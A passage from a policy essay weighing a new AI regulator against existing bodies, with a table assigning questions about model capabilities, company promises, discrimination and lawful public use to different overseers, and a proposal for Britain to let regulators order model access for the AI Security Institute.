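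A new regulator has drawbacks too. It would take years to build and would have to recruit many of its staff from the companies it supervises. If its mandate is catastrophic risk, it may pay little attention to individuals such as job applicants and benefit claimants.

Existing bodies already have legal powers, experience with evasive witnesses and contact with the people whom software affects. Several of their worst failures, including Robodebt, had little to do with technical skill. More money would help them with many of the cases they are likely to get, which concern how an employer or agency uses a model. It wouldn't enable each of them to measure a frontier model's hacking skills, so the two kinds of body should divide the work:

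| Question | Who should lead | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do, and when does it misbehave? | A specialist institute or regulator | A legal right to test the model |
| Did the company keep its promises and report incidents? | A prosecutor, attorney general or regulator's lawyers | Help with reading technical records |
| Did a particular use discriminate or break privacy law? | An equality body or data protection authority | Tests designed with specialists |
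| Did a public agency use the model lawfully? | An ombudsman, audit office or court | Documentation from the developer |
| Did the specialist regulator do its job? | An audit office or ombudsman | Access to the regulator's files |

This arrangement works only if specialists have to answer the other bodies' questions by a deadline, as the AI Office must when a market surveillance authority can't get information about a model. Britain hasn't linked its specialists to its regulators in this way. Its privacy regulator can compel a company to answer but has few people who could test a frontier model. Those people work at the AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel companies. Parliament could let a regulator order a company to give the institute access to a model when an investigation requires it.
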